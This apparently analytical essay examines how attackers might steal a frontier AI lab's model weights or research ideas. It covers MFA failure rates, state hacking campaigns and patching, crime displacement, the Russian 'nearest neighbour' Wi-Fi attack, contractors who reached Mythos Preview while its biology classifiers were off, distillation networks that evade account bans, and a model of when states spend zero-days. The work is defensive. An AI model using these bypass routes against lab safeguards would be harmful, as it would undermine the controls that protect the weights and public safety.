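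That comparison probably overstates MFA's benefit a little. Organisations that turn it on are likely to be more careful in other ways, and nobody assigned accounts to the two groups at random. Microsoft also sells the product. A second test in the same paper is more convincing because it looks only at accounts under attack. Among 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked, the researchers identified 7,861 with MFA where attackers had definitely tried the password. MFA stopped 98.6% of those attacks. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's authentication app.

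MFA can stop nearly every attack on an individual account and still let in many of the attackers who target a lab with thousands of employees, because they need to get into only one account. Suppose an attacker has the passwords of 50 employees. If MFA fails 1.44% of the time, the overall rate in Microsoft's second test, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 52%. With the app's failure rate, it is about 39%. But the attacker would still have to get from that employee's account to the weights.

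Security keys are a stronger second check than phones. RAND puts ordinary MFA in its lowest security level because slightly more advanced tricks can defeat the common versions. It mentions a criminal service that could do this for $400 a month. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got past some forms of MFA, as did the hackers behind the SolarWinds breach. For SL2, RAND therefore discusses security keys, small devices that resist phishing because they respond only to the genuine website. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls for Anthropic's weights, including hardware security keys, two-person approval for access, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. These controls make a stolen password much less useful, although an attacker might still look for a supplier without them.

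### How state-linked groups get in

States use easy paths too. RAND notes that weak passwords, which state hackers consistently exploit, account for nearly half of all security incidents on Google Cloud customers' accounts. In 2015, attackers used a coordinated phishing campaign to get into a Ukrainian power company's network and take control of part of the grid. A target important enough to interest a state therefore doesn't always require an exotic method, but these examples don't show how often states use each method.

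*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) covers 352 campaigns by 86 "advanced persistent threat" groups between 2008 and January 2020. Security companies use that label mostly for state-linked hackers, but the sample also includes criminal groups such as FIN8. The data come from more than 500 public reports and blog posts. Two researchers read each report independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

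The reports mentioned no software flaw in 190 of the campaigns. Phishing aimed at particular people appeared in 252 campaigns, or 72%, some of which also exploited a flaw. Of the 162 campaigns that exploited a flaw, 119 used only flaws that were already in the public US database of vulnerabilities. The other 43, or 12% of all campaigns, used at least one flaw before it was published.

Even the 43 are not all zero-day campaigns in the strict sense, because someone may have reported a flaw privately, or the maker may have released a fix, before the database published an entry. A published flaw also sometimes has no fix yet, so a company can know about it but be unable to patch it. But in most of the campaigns in the sample, the attackers did not use a secret flaw.

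The 12% figure also comes from campaigns in the 2010s, before AI agents could search for flaws. The number of different flaws that attackers exploited before publication grew considerably towards the end of the period, though better reporting may explain part of the growth. A lab therefore shouldn't treat 12% as the chance that its next state attacker will use a zero-day.

### How much faster patching helps

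Di Tizio and colleagues then asked how many campaigns could have got into a company, depending on how quickly it updated five common products: Microsoft Office, Adobe's Flash Player, Acrobat Reader and Air, and the Java runtime. These products featured in 44% of the campaigns that exploited flaws. The researchers worked out which version of each product the company would have had installed each month and compared it with the versions each campaign could exploit.

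| When the company updates | Updates over 12 years | Share of campaigns that could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 360 | 22–58% |
| After one month | 357 | 58–64% |
| After three months | 350 | 72–75% |
| After seven months | 337 | 86–88% |

The figures are ranges because the reports usually give only the month of an attack. When an update and an attack fell in the same month, the lower figure assumes the update came first, and the higher figure assumes the attack did. For a company that updates immediately, the two figures differ by 36 percentage points, so a large share of the attacks must have come in the same month as the update. Most of the benefit from fast patching therefore comes in the first few weeks. Cutting the delay from seven months to three helps a lab much less than cutting it from a month to a day or two.

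Fast patching takes a lot of work, because a company has to check that each update doesn't break anything. Di Tizio and colleagues found an option that takes less work for companies that can't patch immediately. A company that ignored routine updates, and updated only in response to published flaws, within a month of publication, needed 44 updates instead of 357. Between 61% and 67% of campaigns could get in, nearly the same as for a company that installed every update a month late. For a lab whose researchers depend on fragile software, this is a good reason to test the updates that fix known flaws first.

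Patching also has to cover machines that the company doesn't own. RAND describes how attackers got into LastPass, which stores its customers' passwords, through media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. A lab could update every machine in its offices within a day and still be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

The simulation assumes that once a group starts using a flaw, it keeps using it until 2020, which exaggerates the danger to companies that are slow to patch. It also assumes that a group whose exploit fails has nothing else to try, which understates the danger. A real group might send a different exploit or a convincing email the next day, and more than half of the 352 campaigns needed no flaw at all. The figures measure how often patching would have defeated the attackers' original plan, not how often the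 attackers would have given up.

Even with immediate updates and the favourable assumption about timing, more than a fifth of the campaigns could still get in, because patching cannot stop an attack that comes before the patch.

### Why cheap habits don't prove poverty

The 12% could mean that few state-linked groups have zero-days, or that groups with large collections leave most of them unused because, as Joyce said, easier paths are usually open. Public records make it hard to tell which groups lack zero-days and which have them but haven't needed them.

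Suppose two services each attack 100 companies, 90 of which have left a known flaw unpatched. The first service has no zero-days, so it breaks into only those 90. The second uses the known flaw against the 90 and zero-days against the other ten. If investigators discover half of the break-ins through the known flaw but only one in ten of those through zero-days, they will find 45 known-flaw break-ins by each service and one zero-day break-in by the second. The two records look almost identical, since 98% of the second service's discovered break-ins used the known flaw. Yet a lab that patches every known flaw would keep out the first service but not the second.

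The assumption about discovery is reasonable, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. A count of published campaigns will therefore miss more of the expensive operations than the cheap ones, and the real share of zero-days is probably higher than Di Tizio and colleagues found.

Their data also contain signs that attackers had more capabilities than they usually used. Attackers first exploited about 40% of the 118 identified flaws before publication, even though most campaigns used flaws that were already public. Other groups went on using many of the same flaws for months or years afterwards. RAND's scores are consistent with this, since RAND gives routine state operations a 5 both for attacking outdated software and for using individual zero-days.

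A better test would compare how the same group treats well-defended and poorly defended targets. It would support the escalation view if the group used zero-days against the first and stolen passwords against the second, and the protection view if the group mostly left the well-defended targets alone. Di Tizio and colleagues combine all targets in their totals, but they suggest breaking down the campaigns by target in future work.

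Still, how a state usually attacks matters to a lab that is not one of its top priorities. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 routine operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. If the teams running routine operations mostly use easy paths and have other targets, closing those paths may be enough to deter them. A lab with the world's most capable model should expect to be a top-priority target.

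### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, contractors took an easy path to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, by using an API key. They worked at data-labelling companies, which supply people to rate and test a model's answers. According to The Next Web, the route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was running without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. Nobody obtained model weights or customer data, or broke into Anthropic's core networks.

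Press reports from the same month probably describe the same incident, though the details differ. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of users in a private chat group gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor, and details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. If this account is right, the group needed one person with legitimate access and some information already leaked from another supplier, both of which attackers without state backing could obtain.

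The incident supports part of the view that closing easy paths protects labs. A few people without a large budget reached a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and closing one route shut them out. The incident also shows why a lab has to include its suppliers when it looks for easy paths, since getting an insider into a supplier may take only a job application. Getting one into the lab itself may be expensive, and RAND gives criminals less than a 20% chance of placing their own candidate in a job at the target company. But roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms, and the suppliers vetted them. Anthropic has acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those suppliers.

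But the contractors' route gave them the use of a model, and there is no sign that it could have led to the weights. Anthropic protects the weights with two-person approval and a limit on outgoing data, and an API key doesn't get anyone past either. A key may satisfy a criminal who wants a powerful model for a fortnight, but it won't satisfy a state that wants a permanent copy free from Anthropic's monitoring. So the incident is good evidence that easy paths reach valuable things at a leading lab, but weak evidence about how a thief would get the weights.

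Easy paths may be enough for any attacker to steal a lab's research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that make models better. Experts consulted for the paper rated weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible to exploit for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. An employee can give away an important technique in a conversation or a conference talk, which a limit on outgoing data won't catch. The thief would still have to train a model, which takes far more money and hardware than running a stolen one.

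## Where blocked attackers go instead

An attacker who loses an easy path but has other options can change the method, the target, the timing or the objective. The escalation view covers only a switch to methods that use held-back capabilities. Other changes may be easier for the attacker, and some do less harm.

| What the attacker changes | Example | Cost to the attacker | Harm if it succeeds |
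|---|---|---|---|
| Method, without the reserve | Tricks the support desk after stolen passwords stop working | Often about the same | The same |
| Method, using the reserve | Uses a zero-day it was saving | Higher | The same |
| Target | Attacks a less careful lab | Usually lower | Depends on that lab's model |
| Time | Waits for the next model, or for someone to relax a control | Delay | The same, or more if the next model is better |
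| Prize | Trains its own model on the lab's answers, or steals research ideas | Often lower | Varies |

An attacker who breaks into a supplier to reach a lab has changed method, because the lab is still the target.

### Ordinary crime

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, because a new lock achieves little if the burglar robs the house next door. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular setting. The evaluators had looked for displacement in 102 of these studies, often in several ways. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, breaks down the results.

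| What offenders might change | Checks | Displacement found | Benefits spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 | 100 |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 | 22 |
| Target | 80 | 26 | 19 |
| Method | 49 | 11 | 6 |
| Time | 31 | 11 | 5 |

Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell in places or against targets that the measure didn't cover. One explanation is that offenders don't know exactly where a measure stops. In the thirteen studies with enough data to compare the changes, when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the drop in the protected area, so the measure was still worth having.

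Other reviews have also found that displacement is uncommon. In 1993 Eck found substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review of 43 studies of larger areas, reached the same conclusion.

These figures are rough. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was consistent with displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends treating the percentages as a general guide. Nearly half of the checks were for crime in another place, and only 49 were for a change of method, the change that matters most to an AI lab. Evaluators can also miss offenders who move to another police district or take up a crime that victims rarely report.

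The averages also probably don't apply to states. Much crime doesn't move when it is blocked, because the offender was never very committed. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket to steal a small item, and when Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43% said they would look for another opportunity after being blocked. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals are more likely to move than to stop, and more willing to learn new skills. A state hacking team resembles career criminals more than casual ones. Its members are paid to get into a particular network, and if their own methods fail, they can ask colleagues who know other methods.

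Criminals who shift their crimes after being blocked tend to choose places, targets and methods close to the ones they know, because unfamiliar ones take more effort and carry more risk. This may still apply to state hackers. If so, a blocked team will first try other routine methods and use its held-back capabilities only when those run out.

### Hijackers and metal detectors

Terrorism is a better test of how determined attackers respond. In early 1973 American airports began to screen passengers with metal detectors and inspect their hand luggage. Eleven hijackings took place from 1973 to 1976, and the economist William Landes later estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more without the tighter security and the higher risk of arrest.

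Landes counted only hijackings, but Enders and Sandler (1993) also examined other international terrorist attacks, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations rose. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, an article about Enders's research, describes a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complex attacks.

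*The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) pooled five studies of airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, reports the result as about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The net change was not statistically significant. This only weakly supports one-for-one switching, because total attacks could still have risen or fallen. Four of the five studies also used data from the same two decades, so their findings are not fully independent. The review found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven contained even moderately rigorous evaluations of a counter-terrorism programme.

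In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) separated hijackers by motive. They examined trends in 1,101 attempts from 1931 to 2003, with fuller data on the 828 before 1986. Metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints made new attempts less likely overall. Hijackings to Cuba became rarer after Cuba made hijacking a crime. But the measures significantly reduced only hijackings without a terrorist purpose.

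Dugan and colleagues detected no effect of metal detectors on terrorist hijackings, but Enders and Sandler found a reduction in their data on terrorists. The two teams used different data and definitions, and a real effect on terrorists may have been too small for Dugan and colleagues to detect. On either account, less committed hijackers were easier to stop, while terrorists either kept hijacking planes or turned to something else.

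A state that wants model weights may be as persistent as a terrorist group that wants hostages, but it has fewer alternative targets. The group can take hostages almost anywhere, and airport screening protects only people who fly. The weights of an unreleased model exist in a limited number of places, and the lab can put controls around the files. Whatever method the state uses, it still has to reach those files and take a copy out. The metal-detector studies are good evidence that determined attackers look for alternatives, but not that a state seeking weights will find one that works as well.

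### Bank cards and logins

When British banks replaced signatures with chip cards and PINs, fraud in shops fell. But Böhme and Moore describe how criminals went on cloning British cards and withdrew the money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud also grew rapidly in sales where the shop never sees the card, such as those made online. The banks had correctly predicted lower losses from lost and stolen cards within Britain, but they hadn't expected fraudsters to adapt so quickly, and losses from sales without the card rose well above their forecasts. Many banks then began giving customers devices that checked the PIN for online payments too.

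Böhme and Moore describe which kinds of fraud rose and fell but give no amounts, so total fraud may have risen or fallen. The fraudsters found places that still accepted the old attack, so they didn't need a more advanced one. The new paths were probably about as cheap.

Attackers blocked by a second login check can also switch methods. After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in. Someone who steals the token may be able to use the account without facing the check. An attacker can also call the help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a phone, and ask for a reset. Neither method requires a secret software flaw. RAND found a criminal service that gets past common versions of the check for $400 a month, a price even an amateur could afford.

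Some accounts also let users create an app-specific password, which skips the second check, for older email programs that can't handle it. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes an attack that used such passwords against Keir Giles, an expert on Russian influence operations at the think tank Chatham House. Google has been phasing out these passwords for organisations but still offers them on personal Gmail accounts. An AI lab can therefore disable them on work accounts, but its employees' personal accounts may still be exposed.

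This kind of displacement is a nuisance for a lab, but not much of an argument against hardening. If the new path is as cheap as the old one, the lab can usually close it with the same sort of ordinary work, but until it does, the attacker may be no worse off.

### The neighbour's Wi-Fi

One state operation illustrates this displacement. Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Russian state group APT28, or Fancy Bear, targeted a Washington, D.C., organisation that worked on Ukraine. The security company Volexity investigated, and TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024) describes its findings.

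The hackers guessed the passwords of three employees but couldn't use them on the organisation's internet services, which required a second check. The office Wi-Fi accepted a password alone, but the hackers were thousands of miles away. So they broke into another organisation near the target, found a computer with both a wired connection and a Wi-Fi adapter, and used it to join the target's Wi-Fi from across the street. SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* adds that they had also broken into a third organisation nearby, from which they could connect to the other two.

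After Volexity's first round of fixes, the group lay low for a month and then returned through the guest Wi-Fi. The organisation believed this network was completely separate from its main one, but a single machine could reach both, and the hackers still had an account password that nobody had reset.

This gives the escalation view some support, because a state group that met a good control kept the same target and found another way in. Volexity said the attack "effectively amounts to a close access operation", but without the risk of the spies being caught outside the building. The hackers got much of the benefit of physical presence without sending a close-access team.

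But the new path consisted mostly of easy steps. The passwords were guessable, and neither a neighbour's remote login nor the target's Wi-Fi required a second check. If the Wi-Fi had required one, the hackers would have needed yet another plan. They also exploited a flaw in Windows. TechTarget calls the flaw "previously known" in one place and refers to its use as a zero-day in another, so they may have used a held-back capability. If so, the second login check that had blocked them earlier didn't cause it, because they were already inside when they used the flaw.

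Investigators are also more likely to hear about groups that persist than about groups that give up. A team that guesses three passwords, meets a second check and moves on to an easier organisation leaves little to investigate. The case shows how far a state group will go for a target it wants, but not how likely a group is to do so.

An AI lab could be open to the same approach, since its offices have neighbours too, but reaching the office network would only be the first step. The hackers in the Washington case wanted documents about Ukraine, which are small and often sit on ordinary office computers. Model weights are very large files, and a lab can keep them on separate systems that can't be reached from the office Wi-Fi or with a typical employee's account.

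### Zero-days in other products

Attackers with zero-days also have to choose where to use them, and improvements to one product can push them towards another. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days that Google knew attackers had used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Fewer than one in ten of the 90 were in web browsers, a steep drop from 2021 and 2022. A record 43 were in enterprise technology, the software and equipment that organisations use to run their networks. That was 48% of the total, up from 46% in 2024.

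The Google team thinks the drop in browser attacks partly reflects better browser security and partly reflects attackers getting better at hiding. The pattern is less clear for phones, where the number of operating system zero-days fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025. Some of that rise reflects phones becoming harder to attack, because several attacks combined three or more flaws to achieve one goal, and each flaw counts separately. Researchers also recovered more of these chains in full than before.

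Browsers run web pages in a sandbox, a restricted area meant to keep a malicious page away from the rest of the device. Browser makers had strengthened the sandbox, and attackers were going around it. Every sandbox escape that the team analysed in 2025 went through the operating system or hardware components, such as the software for a phone's graphics chip, rather than a general flaw in the sandbox itself.

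Moving to another product doesn't necessarily make an attack take more resources. Many flaws in enterprise equipment were basic mistakes, such as failing to check what a user had typed, and some gave attackers reliable control without the complicated techniques that browser attacks require. Most firewalls, routers and other devices at the edge of a network also can't run the software that companies use to spot intruders. A state that switched from browsers to these devices may have found a zero-day path that took fewer resources and was harder to detect. Zero-day attacks vary widely in the resources they take, and switching to one is escalation in the sceptics' sense only if it uses up something valuable.

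Annual totals can't show that anyone switched targets, because different attackers favour different products. Companies that sell spyware to governments concentrate on phones and browsers. State espionage groups focus on network equipment, which accounted for just over half of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues attributed to them. A change in the mix of attackers, or in which attacks investigators notice, would change the totals even if every group kept attacking the same products.

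For an AI lab, state groups' preferred targets matter more than the trend. Labs buy firewalls and remote-login systems to close easy attack paths, but state hackers now attack these products. Adding one closes some paths and may open another, so a lab has to weigh the device's own flaws against the protection it provides.

### Distillation instead of theft

Distillation gives an attacker some of a model's abilities without its weights. Anthropic, quoted by thezvi, defines a distillation attack as getting round controls such as regional restrictions to systematically collect a model's answers, without authorisation, for training a separate model. The Chinese companies accused of this have done it openly enough for the US government to name them in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory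 from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency.

The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have collected billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that it makes developing a frontier model much faster and cheaper. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both first came out before GPT-5, so this could only be true of later versions.

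Distillers mostly respond to blocking by changing their methods. They send requests through cloud providers and resellers as well as directly, and their systems switch automatically when a lab blocks one route. They also test the answers for signs that a lab is deliberately making them worse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Switching takes little effort, and the legal risk may be modest. The Institute for Law & AI points out that distillation usually relies on answers that any customer can see, which makes it hard to treat as trade-secret theft. The argument for theft is stronger when the distiller uses coordinated false accounts.

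Labs can make their models' output less useful to attackers, and Anthropic has started to. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text that Fable 5 produces between the steps of a task, because that text helps a rival model learn. When Anthropic tested its defences by training other models on real transcripts, the defences clearly reduced how much those models improved at programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get round them.

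The earlier invented example helps show why Anthropic expects better defences of this kind to make weight theft more attractive. The middling state programme values the weights at $100m, and its best remaining path is a $20m chain of zero-days that works half the time. Suppose it can also distil the model for $10m and values the result at $70m, for a gain of $60m. Stealing the weights as well would add $30m of value if it worked, or $15m on average, which is less than the $20m the attempt costs. If the lab makes distillation impossible, a successful theft adds the full $100m, or $50m on average. The programme then expects to gain $30m after costs, so it tries to steal the weights.

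The leading state, which values the weights at $10bn, tries to steal them whether distillation is easy or difficult. Even if a distilled model gave it $7bn of that value, the remaining $3bn would be worth far more than a chain of zero-days. Better defences against distillation are therefore most likely to change the behaviour of mid-level attackers. Labs also have the best chance of stopping these attackers by other means, so it makes sense to protect the weights better before distillation becomes difficult.

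Blocking one attack can also push attackers to a less harmful one, which criminologists call benign displacement. If a lab protects its weights better, for example, some attackers will settle for distillation. This is usually less harmful than stealing the weights, because the attacker has to train its own model and ends up with an imperfect imitation. But a distilled model can have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

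Anthropic's expectation is a forecast, and the example doesn't account for who the attackers are. The distillers the agencies name are companies, while the most capable potential weight thieves are intelligence services. A company blocked from distilling can get the weights only if it has its own hackers or if a government steals them and shares them. The reaction the agencies and Anthropic have described so far is more distillation through other accounts.

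Distillation also doesn't work on a model that outsiders can't query. Anthropic's internal Model 2 has no public interface, so a state that wants the model's abilities has to find a way into the lab or get them from someone who has access.

### Stealing the ideas

Attackers might also steal research ideas, which may be worth more than the weights to a state that has plenty of chips but is behind in technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, an attacker that stole methods eight months ahead of its own could train an equally good model with about half the computing power.

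Ideas are harder to confine than weights because they appear in code, documents, messages and the memories of the people who work on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could obtain ideas. They mainly recommend dividing up the information so that fewer people and machines hold a whole technique. They expect strict protection of ideas to interfere with research more than strict protection of weights, because it restricts everyday conversation and travel as well as access to files.

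Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that aims for level 4 protection for its weights but only level 2 for its ideas, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Protecting the weights can make that judgement wrong. Once they are at level 4, the ideas are much easier to steal, so attackers who preferred the weights have a reason to switch. The two targets also overlap, since a thief who gets the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

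If blocked attackers steal techniques instead of model weights, the harm comes later but may last longer. Stolen weights give a state one model, which its developer will soon surpass, while a stolen technique can improve every model the state trains afterwards. The state needs chips, data and time to benefit from the technique.

How well the ideas substitute for the weights depends on why the state wanted the weights. If it wants its own AI industry to catch up, the ideas may be more useful, and it has little reason to use its best capabilities to steal the weights. But a state that wants to repeat a cryptographic discovery before other countries can replace the systems at risk needs a model that can already make that discovery.

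## When a state spends a capability it has held back

Even after a lab has closed every ordinary way in, a state that needs the weights themselves may leave a working zero-day unused. Its decision depends on what else it could do with the exploit and how likely the state is to lose it.

Attackers with much less to lose also hold back. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, which draws on two million attack signatures, finds that people who attack internet users in bulk avoid extra work by not adopting a new attack until they expect it to be more profitable than their old ones. A state has another reason to wait, because the capability may be worth more later.

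### A rule for when to use it

Axelrod and Iliev (2014) model this choice in *Timing of cyber conflict*. A state holds a "resource", which can be an exploit, an insider or a combination. Each year it learns the stakes, meaning what it would gain by using the resource that year. It knows how often high stakes come up, but not when they will.

Four quantities matter:

- S is the chance that the resource still works next year if the state uses it now.
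- P is the chance that it still works next year if the state leaves it alone.
- w is the discount on gains that come a year later.
- V is the value of the resource to its holder, counting all future uses. (It is not the value of the weights.)

If the state uses the resource, it gets the stakes now and keeps a future worth wSV. If it waits, it gets nothing now and keeps a future worth wPV. It should therefore use the resource when

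stakes + wSV > wPV

or, after rearranging, when the stakes exceed

T = wV(P − S)

The threshold T is the future value that the state expects to lose by acting. It excludes the price the state paid for the exploit, because that money is spent whether or not the state acts.

V depends in turn on how often the state uses the resource. Let the stakes be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The state then acts in a fraction 1 − T of years and gains (1 + T)/2 on average when it does, so

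V = (1 − T) × [(1 + T)/2 + wSV] + T × wPV

Replacing wV(P − S) with T reduces this to

V(1 − wP) = (1 − T)²/2

The two equations together determine T and V. Here are three cases with w = 0.9.

| Case | P | S | V | T | Chance of use in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.37 | 63% |
| Targets detect attacks better | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 53% |
| Unused capabilities also decay faster | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 83% |

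In the first row, 0.9 × 1.04 × 0.4 gives 0.37, and both sides of the second equation come to about 0.20.

For a theft worth 0.4 on this scale, the state goes ahead in the first case, holds back in the second and goes ahead in the third, where even an unused exploit has only a 50% chance of still working next year. A state is therefore more likely to wait when detection improves, but less likely to wait when exploits stop working sooner.

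In practice, S depends mostly on how likely the target is to notice, and P on how quickly other people find and fix the same flaw. AI is changing the pace of that discovery, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). D'Antoine's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026), written for a security firm in the exploit business, uses "half-day" for a secret flaw in software that AI models are searching heavily. Buyers of such a flaw have to weigh the risks of using it much earlier in its life, which pushes states towards the third row.

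Even perfect detection has a limited effect on T. *CyGym* (2025), a simulation framework for games between attackers and defenders, assumes that the defender learns about a zero-day as soon as the attacker runs it. If an exploit works only once, so that S = 0, T in the first case rises only to 0.51, because the exploit is worth less to begin with and the state has less to lose by using it.

But those figures assume that all targets improve together. If only one lab improves its detection, the exploit keeps its value of 1.04 for use elsewhere. The threshold for attacking that lab is then about 0.65 instead of 0.47, or 0.84 if the lab catches every use. These thresholds assume that the lab accounts for only a small part of the exploit's value. A lab therefore gains more protection when it alone improves its detection than when all targets do.

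### Rare events with very high stakes

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with a die whose faces give the stakes, from 1 to 6. With P = 0.9, S = 0.45 and w = 0.9, the state should act on a roll of 3 or higher. If the stakes on the six faces are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, it should wait for a roll of 5 or 6. They think international affairs resemble the second die, because the most important events matter far more than typical ones. A criminal who sells stolen card details has about the same stakes every day and gains nothing by waiting.

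A state that sees frontier AI as decisive may decide that stealing an AI lab's model weights is what it has been saving its exploits for, but a state saving them for a war over territory may see the same theft as routine espionage that doesn't justify using them.

The historical cases only modestly support the model. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, relied on four zero-days, so its makers had reason to expect it wouldn't last. They also had a lot to gain from delaying Iran's programme before it produced a weapon. The model therefore predicts early use, which is apparently what happened. In 2010, however, China halted rare-earth exports during a dispute over a fishing captain Japan had detained. Japan released him within three days, but it and other importers then invested in new suppliers, so China couldn't use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev think China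 should have waited for higher stakes.

They chose these cases themselves and judged P and S after the fact. To explain why China hacks foreign companies at moderate stakes, they suggest it may have expected a low P or a high S. Almost any behaviour fits the model if the values of P and S are chosen afterwards, so the model is more useful for working out which way a change pushes a state than for predicting a particular attack. The rare-earth case also shows that states sometimes use a capability too early.

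### What each kind of reserve costs to use

The three main kinds of reserve lose different things when a state uses them.

| | Zero-day | Insider | Close-access team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | At every target with the same software | At one lab | Wherever the team can travel |
| What discovery costs | The flaw, at all those targets | The agent and their access | Arrests and a diplomatic dispute |
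| How the state replaces it | Finds or buys another | Recruits again, at a lab now on its guard | Trains or reassigns people |
| Main reason to wait | A more important target | A better model at the same lab | The political moment |

A zero-day in common software has the most uses competing for it, and it is also the capability that others are most likely to hold. *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, a forum post that quotes Google's researchers, describes a set of iPhone exploits that several spyware companies and suspected state groups had used since at least November 2025, against targets in four countries. Any one of those users could have exposed the exploits and made them useless to the rest. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a study of how the United States and China acquire exploits, concludes that governments can almost never be sure that they alone hold a capability.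 A state that suspects others hold the same exploit should assume a lower P and use it sooner.

An insider at an AI lab is useful only against that lab, so the state gives up no other target by using them. It might still wait for a better model. Suppose the insider can steal once and will certainly lose their access afterwards. The state does better to wait a year if next year's model is worth more than 1/(wP) times this year's, where w is the weight it gives next year's gains relative to this year's and P is the chance that an unused insider keeps their access for the year. If w and P are both 0.9, the model's value to the state has to grow by more than 23%. If P is only 0.5, the value has to more than double. A state may therefore leave a well-placed employee alone for years while models improve quickly, and the lab would see nothing unusual.

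Some insiders can steal repeatedly. Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight components of secret hacking tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's February 2026 press release, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. According to SecurityWeek, Williams reportedly blamed a leak on another employee and fired him. Williams was sentenced to prison, and the United States took separate action against the broker and its operators. One case can't show how long insiders usually go undetected, and investigators never hear about those who are never noticed. But the company's business depends on secrecy, and the stolen files were digital, as model weights are.

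A close-access team keeps its skills after an operation, so wV(P − S) leaves out most of what the team risks. Axelrod and Iliev count political damage as part of the gain or loss from acting, which means the chance of arrest and a diplomatic crisis is subtracted from the stakes. States have a strong incentive to avoid these risks. Russian hackers did so by joining a target's Wi-Fi from a neighbour's computer.

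### Exploit prices and the cost of a model

Most public figures for exploit prices are advertised offers, so the Williams case is unusually good evidence of what a buyer actually agreed to pay. The Department of Justice puts the price of the eight components at up to $4m, an average of at most $500,000 each, and the contractor's loss at $35m. Buyers advertise much higher prices for complete tools, especially "zero-click" ones, which work without any action by the victim.

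| Buyer | What it wants | Top advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2025 | Exploits as capable as commercial spyware | $2m before bonuses |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | Flaws in the Chrome browser | $3m |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | iPhone zero-days | $7m |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | A complete zero-click attack by text message | $9m |
| Operation Zero, 2023 | Tools to hack iPhones and Android phones | $20m |

Schneier (2025), in *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*, quotes Apple as saying that bonuses can more than double its award. The prices for Crowdfense, a broker, come from SC Media and SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Williams apparently sold to Operation Zero, a Russian company. 9to5Mac notes that the company's prices may be inflated because the war in Ukraine and sanctions deter sellers.

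In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev cited reports that the best zero-days sold for over $100,000. They expected a busier market to lower the price of each exploit, but top offers have since risen many times over. 9to5Mac, citing TechCrunch, attributes the rise to better security and faster patching by companies such as Apple and Google. Hardening therefore does make exploits more expensive for buyers.

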